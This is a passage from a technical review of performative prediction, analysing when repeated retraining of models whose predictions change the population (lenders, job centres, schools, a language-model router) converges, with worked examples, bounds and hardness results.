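With the study's constants, the last term of that limit, 2L_ℓρ, is 56√ξ nats, where ξ is the share of people who get a place. That is 5.6 nats at 1% and 39.6 at 50%. But the study also restricts the coefficient vector to a length of 1, and its 28 features lie between 0 and 1, so the losses on any two people differ by at most √28, or 5.3 nats. No gap can be larger than that, so the bound is vacuous for every policy in the simulation.

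The plotted formula also omits a factor of D², or 28, from the complexity term. With it restored, the total is about 24 nats when 1% of people get training, 21 at 3% and 44 at 50%, so the bound falls at first and then rises. The initial fall comes from the proof technique, which adds a larger penalty for very small reactions when p is 2.

### Counting changed records instead

A much simpler argument gives tighter limits in both parts of the study. The original sample is random, so the classical uniform bound holds for every model at once, including one the company later fits to reacted data. If m of the n records then change, any model's average loss on the sample changes by at most m/n times the range of the loss. The argument does not need strong convexity or a sensitivity, and avoids the exponent 1/ν.

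Suppose the job centre limits the coefficient vector to length 1 in the first part of the study. With four features between 0 and 1, losses then span at most 2 nats. At 95% confidence, the classical margin for 60,147 people is about 0.03, and the reaction adds 2 × 0.030 = 0.06, for a total of 0.09. Doubling the length limit would double this total.

In the simulation, the population also reacts, so the penalty for the reaction doubles. The bound is 0.19 nats when 1% of people get training, 0.61 at 5% and 1.14 at 10%. The trade-off remains, but the bound is informative when few people react.

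If the population has not reacted, a company that kept its original records can do better still by scoring the retrained model on those records and adding only the classical margin. It doesn't need to estimate the effect of the sample's reaction, because the original records did not change.

### Whether to keep the first model

Rodemann and colleagues advise using the initial model θ̂₀ outside the sample, and using the reactions in the sample only to estimate how far that model will shift the population. They reason that G_T grows with every round, so θ̂₀ has the lowest bound on excess risk. This ranks the models by their bounds, but a model with a higher bound can have a lower error.

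The lender is a counterexample, because its first fit has excess risk on the shifted population and retraining removes it. The advice is sound when the population doesn't change, since the first fit is then the best one.

Retraining can also go wrong, as a small example based on the simulation shows. Suppose 10% of job seekers are in group A and have an 80% chance of staying unemployed, while the other 90% are in group B and have a 30% chance. There are training places for 10% of job seekers. The first model gives all the places to group A, and everyone in it finds work. A model retrained on these outcomes predicts no risk for group A, so it gives the places to members of group B. As a result, 32% of all job seekers stay unemployed, compared with 27% under the first model.

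Under squared loss, each model has an excess risk of about 0.065 on the population it produces. The bound would rank the first model higher, but that model's advantage comes from who gets training, not from accuracy. With a record of who received training, the job centre could see that group A's success depended on the courses and avoid the mistake.

### Generality and checkable assumptions

Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose and attribute this to the bounds' generality. The bounds cover both strategic behaviour and the effects of treatments, and allow features, outcomes or both to change. Kirev and colleagues' bound, by contrast, shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but only if the analyst has the right formula for the reaction.

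Strong convexity is a restrictive assumption, as Rodemann and colleagues concede, and it excludes ordinary neural networks. They argue that analysts can check this assumption because they choose the loss and the model class, whereas they can only estimate how people react. They suggest that future work could replace convexity with stronger assumptions about the reaction.

That defence holds for a single reaction, where the bound on the gap uses the observed response rate, not ε. From the second reaction on, the factor G_T depends on ε, which is a property of people's behaviour. The analyst cannot check ε by inspecting the loss, and has to estimate it by experiment or assume a value.

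## Retraining on fresh data until the model is stable

An operator that samples new people each round trains on data from the current model's distribution, so it can correct for the shift its last deployment caused. Proving that this works requires showing that exact retraining approaches a stable model and that sampling errors do not build up across rounds.

### Why exact retraining converges

Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest risk on D(θ), so that exact retraining replaces θ with G(θ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two models,

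‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

The proof bounds a single gradient from both sides. It is simplest when the best models lie strictly inside the allowed parameter range.

1. On D(θ), the gradient of the risk is zero at G(θ). Because the loss is γ-strongly convex, the gradient at G(θ′) has length at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
2. On D(θ′), the gradient of the risk is zero at G(θ′). The two distributions are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and β-smoothness limits the change in the gradient to β times that distance. On D(θ), the gradient at G(θ′) therefore has length at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
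3. Combining the two bounds and dividing by γ gives the result.

Let q = εβ/γ. If q is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one stable model θ_PS, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most q. Retraining comes within r of θ_PS after at most ln(‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖/r)/(1 − q) rounds, rounded up. For the lender starting at a forecast of 0, with r = 0.001, this formula gives 8 rounds, although 4 are enough. With a starting distance of 0.375 and q = 0.9, it gives 60 rounds.

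The condition ε < γ/β cannot be relaxed without further assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a squared loss, for which β = γ, and an outcome that always equals 1 + εθ. Each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ, which multiplies the distance between any two models by exactly ε. When ε = 1, no stable model exists and θ rises by 1 every round. When ε > 1, a stable model exists, but retraining moves away from it. When ε < 1, the same example shows that the rate qᵗ is the best possible. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) states this result as a lower bound.

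Strong convexity is also necessary. If the loss is βyθ, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, unless it starts at 0.

These are worst cases, and retraining can converge even when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their features, and retrained the model by repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step per round. The model converged for small values of ε, although every value they tested exceeded the limit in their theorem.

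### The finite-sample theorem

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a theorem for repeated empirical risk minimisation, with n_t new examples from D(θ_t) in round t. It uses the same constants as before and adds a condition on the tails of the data: for some a > 1 and μ > 0, the expected value of exp(μ|z|ᵃ) is finite under every D(θ). Let m be the dimension of a data point, r the target distance and δ the failure probability. If ε < γ/(2β) and

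n_t = O((εr)⁻ᵐ ln(t/δ)),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ r for every t ≥ ln(‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖/r) / (1 − 2εβ/γ).

Fournier and Guillin's theorem gives the sample size needed to keep the batch's empirical distribution within εr of D(θ_t) in Wasserstein distance, with failure probability at most 6δ/(π²t²) in round t. These bounds sum to δ over all rounds.

- If θ_t is more than r from the stable model, the batch is at most εr + ε‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ from D(θ_PS), which is less than 2ε‖θ_t − θ_PS‖. Retraining then works as if the sensitivity were 2ε, and the distance shrinks by a factor of at least 2εβ/γ.
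- If θ_t is within r, the batch is at most 2εr from D(θ_PS). The next model is then at most (2εβ/γ)r from the stable one, so it stays within r.

The sample size is impractical unless the data's dimension m is very small. With ε = 0.2, r = 0.1 and ten-dimensional data, (εr)⁻ᵐ is 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷ examples per round before constants. For one-dimensional data, the formula gives too small a sample. The exponent should be 2 instead of 1, because even the error in estimating a single default rate from n examples shrinks only as 1/√n.

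The factor of 2 in the condition on ε, and the ε in the sample size, both come from the way the proof divides the cases. If the batch is within w of D(θ_t), the contraction argument gives directly

‖θ_{t+1} − θ_PS‖ ≤ q‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ + (β/γ)w.

For any ε below γ/β, repeating this brings the distance down towards r if w is (γ/β − ε)r. The lender then needs w = 0.8r instead of 0.2r, which in ten dimensions would take about a million times fewer examples, although the exponent m is unchanged. This choice of w also removes an oddity of the theorem, whose sample size grows without limit as ε approaches zero, even though the problem becomes easier.

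### Bounding the error in the model instead

Removing the exponent requires a different approach. A batch can be far from its distribution in Wasserstein distance and still produce almost the right model, because the fit depends on the data only through the gradient of the loss.

Given the history, G(θ_t) is a fixed model, so the average gradient of the batch at G(θ_t) is an average of n independent terms. Suppose each term has an expected squared distance of at most σ² from its mean. The average is then typically within σ/√n of the true gradient. By strong convexity, the fitted model is at most 1/γ times this error from G(θ_t). Adding the contraction gives a bound on the root-mean-square distance from the stable model after t rounds:

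qᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖ + σ / (γ√n (1 − q)).

The dimension of the data can affect σ but no longer appears as an exponent. For the lender with 1,000 new borrowers per round, the second term is 0.019, and the true value is 0.016.

Several published analyses also avoid estimating the whole distribution. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) does so for learners that take gradient steps. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) analyses repeated empirical risk minimisation directly, assuming q < 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* makes no assumption about the distribution map, but its learner retrains on all past data and then chooses at random among the models it has produced.

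### How error carries over between rounds

The bound above adds the errors of all rounds as if they pointed in the same direction. For the lender, an exact calculation is possible. If its forecast is d above the stable value, the default rate rises by εd, so the next forecast inherits an error of εd and adds sampling noise of its own. Let v = p(1 − p)/n be the variance of a default rate estimated from n independent borrowers. Near the stable forecast, the variance V_t of the forecast follows

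V_{t+1} = ε²V_t + v,

which settles at v/(1 − ε²). The increase over v is 4% at ε = 0.2 and a factor of 5.3 at ε = 0.9. A lender that ignored the inherited error at ε = 0.9 would report 95% confidence intervals that contained the stable forecast only about 61% of the time.

A larger variance does not always mean a larger excess risk on the shifted population. Under squared loss, this excess risk is the squared difference between the forecast and the default rate it produces. If the default rate moves with the forecast, the difference stays small even when both are far from the stable value. If the default rate moves the other way, as when a warning prompts people to save, the difference grows. The table compares the variance and the excess risk with their values when nobody reacts.

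| Change in default rate per unit change in forecast | Variance of forecast | Average excess risk on the shifted population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 5.3 | 19 |

The sensitivity ε is 0.9 in both of the last two rows, so a bound that depends only on ε must hold for the worse of the two.

Averaging the models from several rounds reduces the noise. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* discards the models from an initial period, to keep the starting model from influencing the average, and averages the later ones. Both periods last on the order of (ln n)/(1 − q) rounds. Averaging is less effective when errors persist from round to round. If the default rate moves with the forecast, the average of 10 later forecasts has a variance of 0.15v at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.9, even the average of 100 has a variance of 0.9v, barely lower than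 that of one batch without feedback.

### Confidence regions for models with many parameters

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, proved the first central limit theorem for repeated empirical risk minimisation. Gao and colleagues extend it to repeated gradient descent, and for a fixed number of rounds they no longer need q to be below 1. Let θ_t be the model that exact retraining would reach after t rounds and θ̂_t the one fitted to samples of size n. As n grows, √n(θ̂_t − θ_t) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance V_t, where V₀ = 0 and

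V_{t+1} = ∇G(θ_t) V_t ∇G(θ_t)ᵀ + Σ_t.

The matrix ∇G contains the derivatives of the retrained model with respect to the deployed one, and replaces the lender's ε. Σ_t is the covariance of an ordinary fit to the current batch. The learner can estimate Σ_t from that batch alone, but not ∇G, which depends on how the data would change under a different model. Gao and colleagues estimate ∇G by policy perturbation.

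1. In each round, the learner deploys its current model to most people. It also deploys slightly altered versions to separate groups, each with one parameter raised by a small amount η. A company might do this by charging slightly different prices in different local markets.
2. It fits a model of the score, which is the derivative of the log density of the data with respect to the deployed parameters. The differences between the groups supply the information about this derivative.
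3. It multiplies the estimated score by the gradient of the loss for each example, averages the products, and rescales by the curvature of the loss to get ∇G.

η must shrink as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n, because otherwise sampling noise would obscure the differences. A model with 50 parameters needs 50 altered versions in every round.

The resulting confidence region covers θ_t. To cover the stable model, Gao and colleagues enlarge the region by Bqᵗ, where B is an upper limit on the starting distance. This step still requires a limit on q that holds for all models, which the estimate of ∇G at one model does not provide. For large t, the width of the region shrinks as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/m) in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem. With ten-dimensional data (m = 10) and 10,000 examples per round, these rates are 0.01 and 0.40, ignoring constants.

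Gao and colleagues tested the method in simulations of three settings.

- In a lending market, high interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers, so the lender's model changes who applies. The researchers ran one version with weak feedback and one with strong feedback.
- In a school, students with low predicted success are more likely to receive help, which changes their later grades. The student profiles come from an educational dataset, and a neural network fitted to it simulates the grades.
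- A router sends maths and common-sense questions to a fast or a slow mode of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It makes five attempts per question, and the mode that produced the best answer becomes the label for retraining.

The table shows how often nominal 95% regions contained the stable model in 10,000 runs.

| Setting | Size of ∇G | One fit, no retraining | Retraining, current round's error only | Retraining, with inherited error |
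|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| School | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The one-off fit performs poorly because its region surrounds the wrong model. With strong feedback, the region covered its own target in 95% of runs but the stable model in only 4.4%. Retraining solves most of this problem in every setting. Accounting for inherited error visibly changes coverage only when feedback is strong, and enlarging the region by Bqᵗ hides part of that change. Without the enlargement, as when the target is θ_t itself, ignoring inherited error reduced coverage to 88.8%. The lender's formula predicts 89.2% at ε = 0.57, so it is a good guide to when the correction matters.

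The experiments test the covariance recursion more thoroughly than they test policy perturbation. In the school and routing settings, the researchers did not need to estimate the score because they knew it from the rules they had programmed. In the strong-feedback lending test, they gave the method a correctly specified family of score models. A real lender would have neither a known score nor a correctly specified family of models.

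The routing feedback was also mild. The stable router used the slow mode for 53% of questions, up from 50% at the start, and average utility rose from 0.483 to 0.500.

### How often to deploy

So far the learner has fitted a complete model in every round. It can instead take one gradient step per example, but it must then decide when to release the updated model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare greedy deployment, which releases the model after every step, with lazy deployment, which takes many steps on data from one deployed model before releasing the next. Both converge if ε is below γ/β. They also show that exact repeated gradient descent converges under the same condition with a suitable step size, which Perdomo and colleagues had left as an open question.

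After k examples, greedy deployment has an expected squared distance from the stable model of at most

M / ((γ − εβ)²k + 8L²),

where M depends on the gradient noise and the starting distance, and L describes how fast the gradients grow away from the best model. This 1/k rate is the same as without feedback, except that γ − εβ replaces γ.

Lazy deployment collects a number of examples proportional to kᵃ before the k-th release, where the learner chooses a > 0. Its expected squared distance is roughly q²ᵏ times the starting value, plus a term of order k⁻ᵃ. The table gives the order of the numbers each method needs to bring the typical distance down to r, with values for r = 0.01. It omits constants and, for lazy deployment, a small loss in the exponents.

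| Method | Deployments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1/r² = 10,000 | 1/r² = 10,000 |
| Lazy, a = 1 | 1/r² = 10,000 | 1/r⁴ = 100 million |
| Lazy, a = 2 | 1/r = 100 | 1/r³ = 1 million |
| Lazy, a = 4 | 1/√r = 10 | 1/r^2.5 = 100,000 |

Under these bounds, greedy deployment uses the fewest examples, and lazy deployment with a large a uses far fewer releases. But when feedback is strong, the constants change the comparison. For the lender's loss, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces (γ − εβ)² from 2.56 to 0.04, so greedy deployment needs about 64 times as many examples for its guarantee. The corresponding constant for lazy deployment is proportional to 1/(1 − q²), which rises only fivefold. It rises less because the data stay fixed between releases, so feedback does not slow progress towards G(θ_t). Lazy deployment still needs enough releases for exact retraining to converge. At q = 0.9,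 ten rounds would leave 35% of the starting distance to the stable model.

Simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues match this pattern. When they estimated the mean of a normal distribution that shifted with the estimate, greedy deployment did better under weak feedback and lazy deployment did better under strong feedback. Lazy deployment also did much better in a credit simulation with ε far above the guaranteed range, although the researchers had to adjust the step sizes by hand.

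The order-of-magnitude table can make greedy deployment look more efficient than it is. For the lender starting at a forecast of 0.3, the greedy theorem guarantees a typical distance of 0.01 after about 7,800 borrowers and as many releases. Ordinary retraining on three batches of 2,500 borrowers reaches the same distance with three releases. Greedy deployment also requires each borrower to react to the latest model before the lender takes the next step, which a lender could hardly arrange.

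### When the population remembers earlier models

People may react to a model gradually, or keep reacting to one that the operator has already replaced. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore lets the next distribution depend on both the current distribution and the deployed model. A single ε limits both kinds of dependence, as Rodemann and colleagues also assume. A stable point is now a pair of a distribution and a model, where the model fits the distribution best and deploying it leaves the distribution unchanged.

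By the same argument as for the factor g in those bounds, each round multiplies the distance between two populations by at most ε(1 + β/γ). Retraining converges if this is below 1, which is the same as the condition that Brown and colleagues state:

ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β.

When β = γ, the limit on ε falls from 1 to 1/2. An example shows that this limit is also tight. Suppose the outcome is a single number that becomes 1 + ε(old outcome + forecast) after each deployment. Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so each change in the outcome is 2ε times the previous one, and the changes shrink only if ε < 1/2.

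This condition can be too strict because it uses one ε for both kinds of dependence. In another of their examples, a share h of the population's distribution responds to the current model each round, and the rest stays as it was. Treating the two parts separately, each round multiplies the distance by at most

(1 − h) + hq,

which is below 1 whenever q is. This kind of memory slows retraining but does not prevent it from converging. If half of the borrowers' reaction appears each year, the lender's joint sensitivity is 0.5, and the general condition just fails. But the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the default rate goes from 30% to 33%, then 34.8%, and on towards 37.5%.

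An operator can also wait for the population to settle before retraining. An expanded version of *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) analyses this strategy as Delayed RRM. Delayed RRM comes within r of a stable point in O(ln²(1/r)) rounds, compared with O(ln(1/r)) for retraining every round, but it may need fewer retrainings. If the lender retrained every three years, each retraining would multiply the distance from the stable default rate by 0.3 instead of 0.6. Three annual retrainings would multiply it by 0.22, so waiting makes sense only if retraining is expensive.

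Memory can also produce cycles. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants in three groups that learned about a new model after different delays. With a large ε, the bank's model moved in a periodic pattern that did not appear in the simulation without memory.

### Measuring sensitivity in predictions

To cover neural networks, the theory cannot assume strong convexity in the model's parameters. Parameters are also a poor basis for measuring sensitivity, because two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions, giving people no reason to react differently to them. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure sensitivity by how much the data change when the predictions change.

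They measure the change in the data with the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability:

χ²(Q′, Q) = ∫ (Q′(z) − Q(z))² / Q(z) dz ≤ ε‖f′ − f‖².

Here Q and Q′ are the distributions that the prediction functions f and f′ produce, and ‖f′ − f‖² is the average squared difference between their predictions on the original population. The loss has to be γ-strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared loss is for any network. Let M be the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction. Let C limit how much larger the average squared difference between two models can be on the original population than on a shifted one. If the class of prediction functions is convex, each round multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

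√(Cε) M/γ.

The proof follows the same steps as before, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in place of the Wasserstein argument. For the lender, this ε is 0.04/0.21 = 0.19 and the factor is 0.44. Retraining still provably converges, but this bound is looser than the 0.2 from the parameter-based theory.

Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks' predictions may need a larger network. Mofakhami and colleagues cover this case for squared loss. The factor doubles, and the predictions converge only to a neighbourhood of the stable ones. Its size is proportional to κ, the largest error with which the network can approximate the best possible predictor.

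The χ² divergence is a restrictive choice because it is infinite if a model leads people to present features that nobody had before. This excludes many forms of strategic behaviour. Wasserstein distance would allow them, but Mofakhami and colleagues construct a case in which retraining with that distance alternates between two models forever, however small ε is.

They tested the theory on credit records with a small neural network. In their simulation, the bank rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + u, where the model's prediction f(x) lies between 0 and 1 − u. A rejected applicant gets new values for features such as the number of open credit lines. The factor for a convex class is (1 − u)/u, so the guarantee requires u > 0.5, and for networks it requires u > 0.67. Retraining converged at u = 0.7 and u = 0.9. But at u = 0.7, the bank rejects every applicant with a probability of at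 least 70%, and the model's predictions can raise it by at most 30 percentage points. The guarantee therefore applies only when most of the resampling would happen whatever the model predicts.

The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best model for each exact distribution. An ordinary generalisation bound can account for the error from sampling. If the fitted model's excess risk on the current distribution is at most Δ, strong convexity puts its predictions within √(2CΔ/γ) of the best ones in a convex class, and each round adds at most this much error. With C = γ = 1 and Δ = 0.001, each round adds at most about 0.045. At a contraction factor of 0.5, the accumulated error would be at most about 0.09.

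Khorsandi and colleagues improve the factor to √ε M/γ by measuring differences between predictions on the shifted population instead of the original one. They prove that ordinary retraining cannot do better under these assumptions. They then propose training on an equal mixture of the last two rounds' data and state that this converges for √ε M/γ up to 1.155 when C is close to 1.

Using older data helps when raising the forecast makes the outcome less likely. Suppose the outcome's probability is 0.5 − 1.1(θ − 0.5), where θ is the forecast and is restricted to between 0.49 and 0.51. Then √ε M/γ is 1.12. Ordinary retraining overshoots 0.5 by more each time, until it alternates between the two ends of the range. Training on the mixture of older and new data converges to 0.5.

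If the reaction reinforces the forecast, so that the probability is 0.5 + 1.1(θ − 0.5), the constants are the same. Direct calculation shows that the changes in the forecast then grow by about 7% per round until the forecast reaches the edge of its range. This contradicts the lemma behind the 1.155 threshold, which implies that each change is at most 0.97 times the larger of the previous two. The lemma therefore fails for this reaction, and an operator should not rely on the higher threshold without knowing whether people's reaction reinforces the forecast.

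## Retraining when the feedback is too strong to settle

Suppose a lender's warnings make borrowers so careful that a forecast of θ produces a default probability of 1 − 1.2θ, or 0 where that would be negative. Under squared loss, εβ/γ is 1.2, which is above the convergence limit of 1. The stable forecast is 1/2.2, or about 0.455. But a lender that starts at 0.4 and refits to each round's default rate moves to 0.52, 0.376 and 0.549, because every round multiplies the distance from 0.455 by −1.2. The twelfth retraining gives a forecast of 0, after which the forecast alternates between 1 and 0. Everyone defaults when the forecast is 0 and nobody does when it is 1, so the squared loss is 1 in every round, the worst possible, compared with 0.248 at the stable forecast. Larger samples would not help, since the lender in this example already knows each default rate exactly.

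The lender can fix this by forecasting the mean of all past outcomes. From the same start, its forecasts are 0.52, 0.448, 0.4528 and 0.4538. After t rounds the newest data make up only 1/t of the average, so each retraining multiplies the distance from 0.455 by 1 − 2.2/t, and the overshooting soon stops. This method works for any continuous reaction in which a higher forecast lowers the default rate, however steeply. An equal mixture of the last two rounds, as Khorsandi and colleagues propose, would also settle here, but it fails once the slope is steeper than −2.

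Old data slow convergence when the reaction to a forecast reinforces it. If the default rate rises by 0.9 points for each one-point rise in the forecast, retraining on only the latest round halves the distance to the stable forecast in seven rounds, while retraining on all past data takes about 530 rounds.

### Predictions that flip every round

Classifiers can oscillate too. Kirev and colleagues' *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* describes a credit simulation that kept the borrowers' features fixed and redrew their outcomes after each retraining. A borrower whose original default probability was p defaulted with probability 0.8p if the model predicted default, and 0.52 + 0.48p if it predicted repayment. Retraining eventually alternated between two classifiers.

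Anyone predicted to repay defaults with a probability of at least 0.52, so a flexible classifier predicts default for that person next time. Anyone predicted to default does so with probability 0.8p. For most people p is below 0.625, which makes this probability less than one half, so the prediction flips back to repayment. Borrowers with p above 0.625 continue to be predicted to default.

With other constants, under which predictions tended to come true, retraining converged to the classifier with the lowest performative risk, though partly by luck. A prediction of default there leads to default at least 80% of the time, and a prediction of repayment leads to default at most 50% of the time. A perfectly flexible classifier would therefore have kept whatever predictions it started with.

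In both settings the outcomes jump when a prediction switches labels, so no finite sensitivity ε describes the reaction. A jump can also remove the stable model. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise, so no forecast equals the outcome it causes. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Starting from 0 and retraining on the mean of all past outcomes gives forecasts of 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. These approach 1/2, which is not stable because it produces an outcome of 1.

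### From low regret to a stable mixture

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that such a sequence is nevertheless stable in a weaker sense. Let μ be a mixture, meaning a probability distribution over models. The operator draws a model θ from μ and deploys it, and the data then come from D(θ). The mixture is stable within α if

E_μ[R(θ, D(θ))] ≤ min over θ′ of E_μ[R(θ′, D(θ))] + α.

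No single replacement model would beat the mixture by more than α on the pooled data the mixture produces. A stable model is the special case in which μ contains one model.

The theorem concerns online algorithms, which choose each θ_t from past data and then observe z_t, drawn from D(θ_t). Regret here is the kind used for online learnability, measured on the data that actually arrived:

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ).

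An algorithm has sublinear regret if Regret_T/T tends to zero for every sequence of data, even when each example depends on the model just chosen. Regret_T is different from regret against the performative optimum. If a deterministic algorithm has sublinear regret and the loss is bounded, then for any distribution map D, the uniform mixture of θ₁, …, θ_T is stable to within Regret_T/T, in expectation over the data.

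To prove this, fix an alternative θ′ and let V_t be the expected advantage of θ′ over θ_t on D(θ_t), minus its actual advantage on z_t. Then

(1/T) Σ [R(θ_t, D(θ_t)) − R(θ′, D(θ_t))] = (1/T) Σ V_t + (1/T) Σ [ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′)].

The left-hand side is the mixture's excess over θ′. The history determines θ_t before z_t arrives, so V_t is a martingale difference and the first sum has expected value zero. The second sum is at most Regret_T/T by the definition of regret. The argument needs no sensitivity assumption because no step compares D(θ_t) with D(θ_{t+1}).

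For the lender that forecasts the mean of past outcomes, the t-th outcome adds exactly (y_t − θ_t)²/t to the regret, so the total is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is no more than 1 + ln T. With 10,000 borrowers, one per round, the mixture is stable within about 0.001. In contrast, the regret of a lender that cycles between 0 and 1 grows by 0.75 every round, because it loses 1 per round where a constant forecast of 0.5 would have lost 0.25 on the same outcomes.

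Standard regret bounds give rates for other losses. In the table, G is the largest gradient and w is the greatest distance between two models in the class.

| Loss | Algorithm | Limit on the expected stability gap |
|---|---|---|
| γ-strongly convex | Retraining on all past data, or gradient steps of size 1/(γt) | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |
| Convex | Gradient steps of size w/(G√t) | 3Gw/(2√T) |
| Squared or log loss with d parameters | Online Newton step, which also uses past gradients to estimate curvature | Order d ln T/T |

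These rates avoid the exponential dependence on dimension in Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample theorem.

However, this guarantee holds only in expectation. It averages over all possible runs and compares them with one alternative fixed in advance, so in any particular run, an alternative chosen afterwards might still beat the mixture. A high-probability version of the theorem covers this case by applying the martingale bound to a fine grid of alternatives, which adds a term of order 1/√T. For the lender with 10,000 borrowers, the guarantee is about 0.09 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.001 in expectation. It is an open question whether the faster rate also holds with high probability for these algorithms.

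### How this fits with the contraction condition

The online theorem can hold even when the contraction condition fails, because it assumes different training data and requires a different object to be stable.

Sometimes the difference hardly matters. When the default probability is 1 − 1.2θ, the forecasts bunch around 0.455, and the latest one is itself nearly stable. In the example with a jump, they never become stable individually. About half of them equal 1/2 and produce an outcome of 1, while the others lie just above 1/2 and produce 0. Judged on its own data, each has an excess risk of about 0.25. On the pooled data, half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so no constant forecast beats 1/2 and the mixture's gap is close to zero. (The paper's formula for these forecasts never exceeds 1/2. If that were right, every outcome would be 1 and the mixture would not be stable.)

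Below the contraction threshold, a mixture can be collapsed into one model. In their later work on deployments, Farina and Perdomo define a slightly stricter form of stability. Let g(θ) be the gradient of θ's risk, with the distribution held at D(θ). The mixture must satisfy

E_μ[g(θ) · (θ − θ′)] ≤ α for every θ′.

For convex losses this implies stability within α. If the loss is also γ-strongly convex, the model θ̄ whose parameters are the mixture's average has an excess risk on D(θ̄) of at most

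α + ((εβ − γ)/2) · S,

where S is never negative and grows with the spread of the mixture. When εβ/γ is at most 1, the second term cannot be positive, so θ̄ is stable within α. This covers the boundary case, where ordinary retraining can fail. With a default probability of 1 − θ, for instance, a lender that starts at 0.4 alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, although their average, 0.5, is stable. Above the threshold, the spread can make the averaged model unstable even though the mixture is fine.

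### Why one stable model can be hard to find

When the model has a single parameter and the default rate responds continuously to the forecast, a stable forecast is easy to find. The lender deploys 0.5, checks whether the default rate is above or below the forecast, and keeps the half of the range on that side. It then repeats the test at the midpoint of the remaining range. Twenty deployments locate a stable forecast to within a millionth, if the lender can measure each default rate exactly. With many parameters, changing one can change which values of all the others are stable, and no such test rules out half of the models.

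In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that the general problem is PPAD-complete just above the contraction threshold. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its defining problem uses a network of one-way paths that is too large to write out, so a short program lists the neighbours of any given node. Each node has at most one way in and one way out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. The path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

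A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and an efficient algorithm for it could be used to solve every other problem in the class efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is PPAD-complete for general games. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for these problems or proved that none exists.

The proof needs only a squared loss, ½‖θ − z‖², and a linear reaction. Suppose each of d parameters lies between 0 and 1, and people respond to θ with the outcome

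z = θ − λF(θ), where F(θ) = Aθ + b.

Retraining pushes the parameters in the direction −F(θ), and a model is stable if that push is zero or points only into the walls of the box. Anagnostides and colleagues build on an earlier result that finding such a point is PPAD-hard even when the tolerance for F is a constant, about 0.0147. The gradient of the risk is λF(θ), so finding a model that is stable within α solves the problem for F to within α/λ. Setting λ = α/0.0147 makes the two problems equivalent. The matrix A is small enough that the sensitivity is at most 1 + λ, so the hard cases have

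εβ/γ ≤ 1 + α/0.0147.

For α = 0.001, that limit is 1.068. The learner in this construction may know A and b exactly, so the obstacle is computation, and more data would not remove it.

The required accuracy determines how far above 1 the difficulty begins. The table summarises what is known about finding one model that is stable within α, where c is a constant that differs between rows.

| εβ/γ | Finding one stable model |
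|---|---|
| Below 1 | Ordinary retraining converges, though slowly near 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Retraining can cycle, but another method takes time polynomial in d and ln(1/α) |
| Up to 1 + cα⁴ | A method exists that takes time polynomial in d and ln(1/α) |
| Up to 1 + cα | A method exists that takes time polynomial in 1/α |
| Up to 1 + α/0.0147 | PPAD-complete |

The fourth row follows from 2025 work by Jelena Diakonikolas and matches the hardness result except for the constant, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt.

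Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that relies on no unproved conjecture. Suppose a learner can submit any model and see only the result of retraining exactly on the data that model produces. In the worst case, finding an approximate fixed point takes a number of submissions exponential in d, even at constant accuracy and with εβ/γ close to 1.

### Why mixtures escape the hardness

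The online theorem applies to these hard cases, and its guarantee holds in every run because their outcomes involve no randomness. With 100 parameters, G is about 10 and γ is 1, and retraining on all past data produces a mixture that is stable within 0.001 after roughly 720,000 deployments. That number grows only in proportion to d/α, up to a logarithmic factor.

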